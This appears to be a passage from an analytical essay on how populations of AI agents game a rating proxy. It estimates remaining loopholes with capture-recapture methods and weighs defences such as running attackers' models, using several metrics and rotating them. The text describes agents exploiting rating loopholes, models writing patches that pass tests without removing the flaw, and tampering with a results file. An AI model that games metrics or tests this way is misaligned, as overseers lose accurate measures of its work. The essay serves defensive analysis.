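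The mixed population usually needs more repairs. In the ten-loophole example, 100 copies eventually find an average of two loopholes, and five types find 6.7. Suppose every seller uses all the loopholes its type has found, and the operator closes one loophole a week in random order. If one seller using one loophole for one week counts as one case, the uniform population produces an average of 380 cases before all its loopholes are closed, and the mixed population produces 805. Both start with an average of 200 cases a week, but the mixed population's cases take longer to clear because they involve more loopholes. Closing the most popular loopholes first would narrow the gap.

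Operators may take much longer than a week to patch an exploit. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of software flaws to vendors. In every year since 2016, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. If a marketplace took that long, a uniform population that adopted an exploit within two days could use it for three months.

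Large numbers of separate flaws can also overwhelm the people who fix them. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of reports from programmes that sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of reports from programmes that selected theirs carefully. The programmes also differed in the software they covered and in how many of their reports were valid, so volume may explain only part of the difference.

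A single exploit may need several repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models write patches for six serious software flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Similarly, if the marketplace forced sellers to send every buyer the rating link, sellers might send it to unhappy buyers at three in the morning, when they are less likely to respond.

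### Estimating how many loopholes remain

An operator can use the overlap between searchers to estimate how many loopholes nobody has found. Suppose one searcher finds 30 loopholes, another finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The second searcher found a third of the first one's loopholes. If it also found a third of all loopholes, the total is 60, and 20 of them are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

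*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing. A test input corresponds to an animal, and the program behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. The central idea is that rarely seen species provide almost all the information about unseen ones. If many species in a survey appear only once, the survey has probably missed many others.

For more than two searchers, one of these methods is the Chao2 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao. If m searchers find S different flaws, of which Q₁ were each found by exactly one searcher and Q₂ by exactly two, the estimated total is

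S + ((m − 1) / m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂).

Echo's comparison of three models produced 121 distinct issues, 100 found by one model and 20 by two. The estimate is therefore

121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288,

which means that the models found about 42% of the issues and missed about 167. The usual 95% interval is wide, from about 210 to about 420.

The formula is easiest to understand when every searcher finds each flaw with the same probability p. The probability that no searcher finds a given flaw is then (1 − p)^m. The probability that exactly one finds it is mp(1 − p)^(m−1), and the probability that exactly two find it is ½m(m − 1)p²(1 − p)^(m−2). Putting these last two probabilities into the formula's second term gives (1 − p)^m, the probability that no one finds the flaw.

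Echo's counts fit this simple case quite well. With 288 issues and p = 1/6, we would expect 100 issues to be found by only one model, 20 by exactly two and 1.3 by all three. All three models actually found one issue in common. If the estimate is right, a fourth model of similar ability would find about 48 issues, 28 of them new.

Böhme treats the result as a lower bound because some real flaws are harder to find than others, and the hardest are rarely listed. In one experiment, Böhme ran a fuzzer on the software library libxml2 and counted the paths it reached through the program. After 48 hours, the estimates implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but by hour 800 the fuzzer had reached an average of 10,846.

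### Assumptions and false alarms

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the basic two-list method:

- the population does not change between searches;
- all its members are equally likely to turn up;
- the searches are independent;
- nobody mistakes one member for another.

Echo met the first by giving all three models the same version of the code. Chao's formula doesn't need the second, as long as we read the result as a lower bound. The third is doubtful. If the models struggle to find the same flaws, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If each model specialises in flaws that the others miss, or if one finds far more than the others, the estimate may be too high.

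False alarms are a more serious problem for Echo's figure because they violate the fourth assumption. Mistakes that only one model makes increase Q₁, which the formula squares. If 40 of Echo's 100 single-model issues were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 288 to 141.

Models can also agree on a finding that isn't real. According to *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), an Echo press release carried by IT Business Net, all three models initially flagged the same eight findings, but only one survived the filtering. If such shared mistakes stayed in the data, they would inflate the overlap and could lower the estimate. An operator should therefore confirm findings before counting them, no matter how many searchers agree.

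### Why copies make the estimate too low

Suppose the true total is 288 issues, but one type of agent can detect only 60 of them. Each copy of that agent finds each of those 60 with probability 0.8. The table compares three such copies with Echo's three models.

| Searchers | Found by one | Found by two | Distinct issues | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's three models | 100 | 20 | 121 | 288 |
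| Echo's models, if 40 single finds are false | 60 | 20 | 81 | 141 |
| Three copies of one type | 5.8 | 23.0 | 59.5 | 60 |

The copies' lists overlap so much that an operator would conclude that less than one issue remains, when there are still 228. Running more copies would make this wrong conclusion look more certain. The estimate of 60 is correct for the issues this type of seller can find, but a new type might find any of the others.

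Böhme warns that these estimates apply only to what a fuzzer can generate, and compares this to a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. Some program behaviour appears only after an input contains exactly the right code, and the data collected before then would not reveal it. In one of Böhme's tests on an image library, a fuzzer seemed close to its limit at about 2,000 paths, then suddenly reached about 2,500 after 65 hours.

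*The History Is the Detector* (2026) found the same problem with an AI agent. The agent scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. The runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The paper estimates that this setup could produce 302 distinct findings, so the ten runs had covered about 80% of them. But of the 21 vulnerabilities later disclosed in that version, only five had reached the stage where the agent examined candidates, and more runs would not have found the other 16.

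Different searchers can miss the same things too. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web. They noted that the engines tended to index the same pages, so the estimate was a lower bound. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), a later analysis that allowed some pages to be easier to find than others gave a figure about 2.5 times as large.

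An operator can avoid the worst of this error by combining all copies of a model into one list and comparing only the lists of different models. A uniform population then gives one list and no estimate, which is safer than an estimate that is far too low. A mixed population requires more repairs, but it gives the operator a better idea of how many more repairs to expect. That estimate may still be too low, since all ten models in HoF-Bench missed the same 11 flaws.

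### Running the attackers' model first

If all sellers use the same model, the operator can use it too. Before introducing a new rating rule, it could run copies of the model in a simulated marketplace, tell them to raise their scores by any means, and close every loophole they find. This would remove much of the uniform population's speed advantage.

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) makes a similar argument about software. Valsorda, who once led the Go programming language's security team, thinks language models are now as good as almost any security researcher. Maintainers and attackers can both run them, so outside reports no longer provide scarce insight, and keeping a flaw secret matters much less. The hard part is working out which findings are real, and attackers probably face the same bottleneck. Valsorda suggests that maintainers add such analysis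 to their automatic code tests.

The argument depends on both sides having access to equally good models. Valsorda expects open models to match restricted ones within one to three months. Lbath and colleagues estimate a delay of about eight months on security benchmarks, although the open model GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview on an exploit-writing test after only four months. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also supports Valsorda's estimate, but it tested flaws that were already public, which are easier to find than unknown ones.

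Linux developers have adopted a rule based on similar reasoning. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public. The security team explains that several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Anyone who reports such a bug must still keep the code that triggers it private. Linus Torvalds proposed the rule in May 2026, arguing that a bug anyone can find with fairly standard AI tools is not a secret.

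Another participant in that discussion, Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that even if anyone could find a bug, few people may know about it, so announcing it draws attention to it and gives attackers more opportunity. Peisach asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs. There is little sign yet that bugs are running out. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and the monthly number was still rising.

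The kernel's rule suits a uniform population better than a mixed one. If all 100 sellers run the same model, most of them will soon know about a loophole anyway, so announcing it does the operator little harm. In a mixed population, an announcement could give one type's exploit to four types that would never have found it. Unlike Linux, though, the marketplace can change its rules for all sellers at once, whereas many computers run unpatched software long after a fix comes out.

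The main weakness of Valsorda's argument is that a defender who runs one model may miss what another model finds. If a defender had used one of Echo's three models and fixed everything it found, an attacker using another would on average still have had 40 of the 48 issues that the second model found. Many of these issues are unconfirmed, and Echo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a scanner that runs several models. But SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports a similar pattern. Four models reported 53 categories of vulnerability in two codebases, and only two of these were reported by all four. SRLabs did not confirm these findings either, and one model examined only one of the codebases.

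An operator who uses the same model as the attackers would still have to run it many times, because one run may miss what another finds. In the Pillow experiment, three runs found 76% of what all ten found, and five runs found 86%. The operator would also have to use the tools and instructions that sellers are likely to use, because the way agents work affects which flaws they find. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Anthropic's coordinating agents and agents that worked on assigned code found surprisingly few of the same flaws.

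The operator should still search its own proxy for loopholes. Lbath and colleagues report that three software vendors shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code with AI. The scans led to repairs, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws were left for attackers. A thorough search with the right model might let the operator close nearly every loophole that a uniform population of sellers could find. If the population is mixed, the operator would need to repeat the search with each important type, and would still have to expect newcomers to find loopholes it had missed.

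### Does diversity protect a proxy?

So far, diversity among agents has mostly made the operator's work harder. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) seem to claim the opposite in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*. They argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces the harm from proxy failure, and that agents should spend some time apart so that they stay different.

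Most of their examples concern diversity among proxies. Hunger, thirst and the desire for a mate are each imperfect proxies for evolutionary fitness, and an animal does better when it balances them than when it pursues one without limit. They describe addiction as the brain getting stuck on a single goal. Likewise, a person who can look at a problem in several ways is less likely to get trapped by the flaws of any one.

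This is a reason for the marketplace to use several measures of service, but it does not imply that 100 different sellers are safer than 100 copies when all are trying to raise the same rating. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also cite evidence that groups solve problems better when members first work alone and then combine their solutions. If the problem is how to game a rating, the same arrangement should produce more exploits.

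Their example with artificial agents comes closer to this case. If every agent in an evolving population plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays paper will take over, and then one that plays scissors, so the population cycles without improving. A diverse population forces agents to discover truly new solutions. But these agents compete directly, so each can gain by exploiting a weakness in another's strategy. When a seller games its rating, its rivals have no such reason to expose the trick unless the operator rewards them for reporting it. Without that reward, the new solutions that diversity encourages may be new loopholes.

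The short commentary supports its claim with examples instead of a model or an experiment. It makes a reasonable case for varied goals and metrics, but gives almost no evidence that varied agents protect a single fixed metric.

### Using several metrics

Averaging several metrics helps when an exploit works on only one of them. In the earlier ranking example, an exploit used by half of the sellers lowered the correlation between score and quality to 0.71. If the operator averaged four metrics, the correlation would be 0.97 if the exploit worked on one of them, but still 0.71 if it worked on all four.

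In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Chatbot Arena data helped a model on ArenaHard but hardly anywhere else. An operator who used Chatbot Arena and ArenaHard as two separate checks would have seen both scores rise and might have concluded that the model was much better. An unrelated third test would have raised doubts. Comparing unrelated metrics can therefore reveal gaming even when every seller uses the same exploit and no honest sellers are left for comparison.

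Metrics that look separate can also share flaws because the same kind of system produced them. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three versions of a program written by language models achieved only 43% of the benefit of independent versions. An operator who has one model write four grading scripts, or judge service in four ways, may get much less protection than expected. Adding metrics also does little to stop exploits that bypass them altogether, such as editing the file where the operator stores the results.

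The operator could also require sellers to pass every metric. Suppose there are four metrics, and each type of agent can see any given loophole with probability 0.2. If each metric has one loophole, a type can game a single metric 20% of the time but all four only 0.16% of the time. With ten loopholes in each metric, those chances rise to 89% and 63%, and in a mixed population with five types, at least one type can game all four metrics in 99% of cases. Adding metrics is therefore no substitute for closing loopholes, and it can also exclude good sellers who do badly on one measure by chance.

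Publishing every score also has a drawback, since Allouah and Duchi found that leaderboards with many criteria become unreliable sooner. An operator can limit this by using several metrics internally and publishing only a combined result.

### Rotating metrics

The operator could choose one of the four metrics at random after the sellers have finished their work, instead of averaging all four. An exploit that works on one metric would then succeed a quarter of the time, so its average value would be the same. Results would be less predictable for honest sellers, but the operator would have to calculate only one score each time.

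Changing the metric on a schedule relies on sellers needing time to find a new exploit. If the operator introduces a new metric every week, a single agent that makes one attempt a day has a 52% chance of finding a loophole it can see before the metric changes. With 100 copies that share their discoveries, the chance is nearly 100% on the first day. Searching with many copies could therefore make a schedule that once worked well almost useless.

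Blind spots still give the operator some protection. If each new metric has one loophole, no seller exploits it in 80% of weeks when the population is uniform, but in only 33% of weeks when the population is a mix of five types, even though the average share of sellers who exploit it is 20% in both cases.

This benefit depends on the metrics being new. A seller that has found an exploit can reuse it when the old metric returns, just as the agents in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* kept using the hidden solution once they had discovered it. If an operator rotates through the same four metrics, sellers will eventually learn to game every one that their types can exploit.
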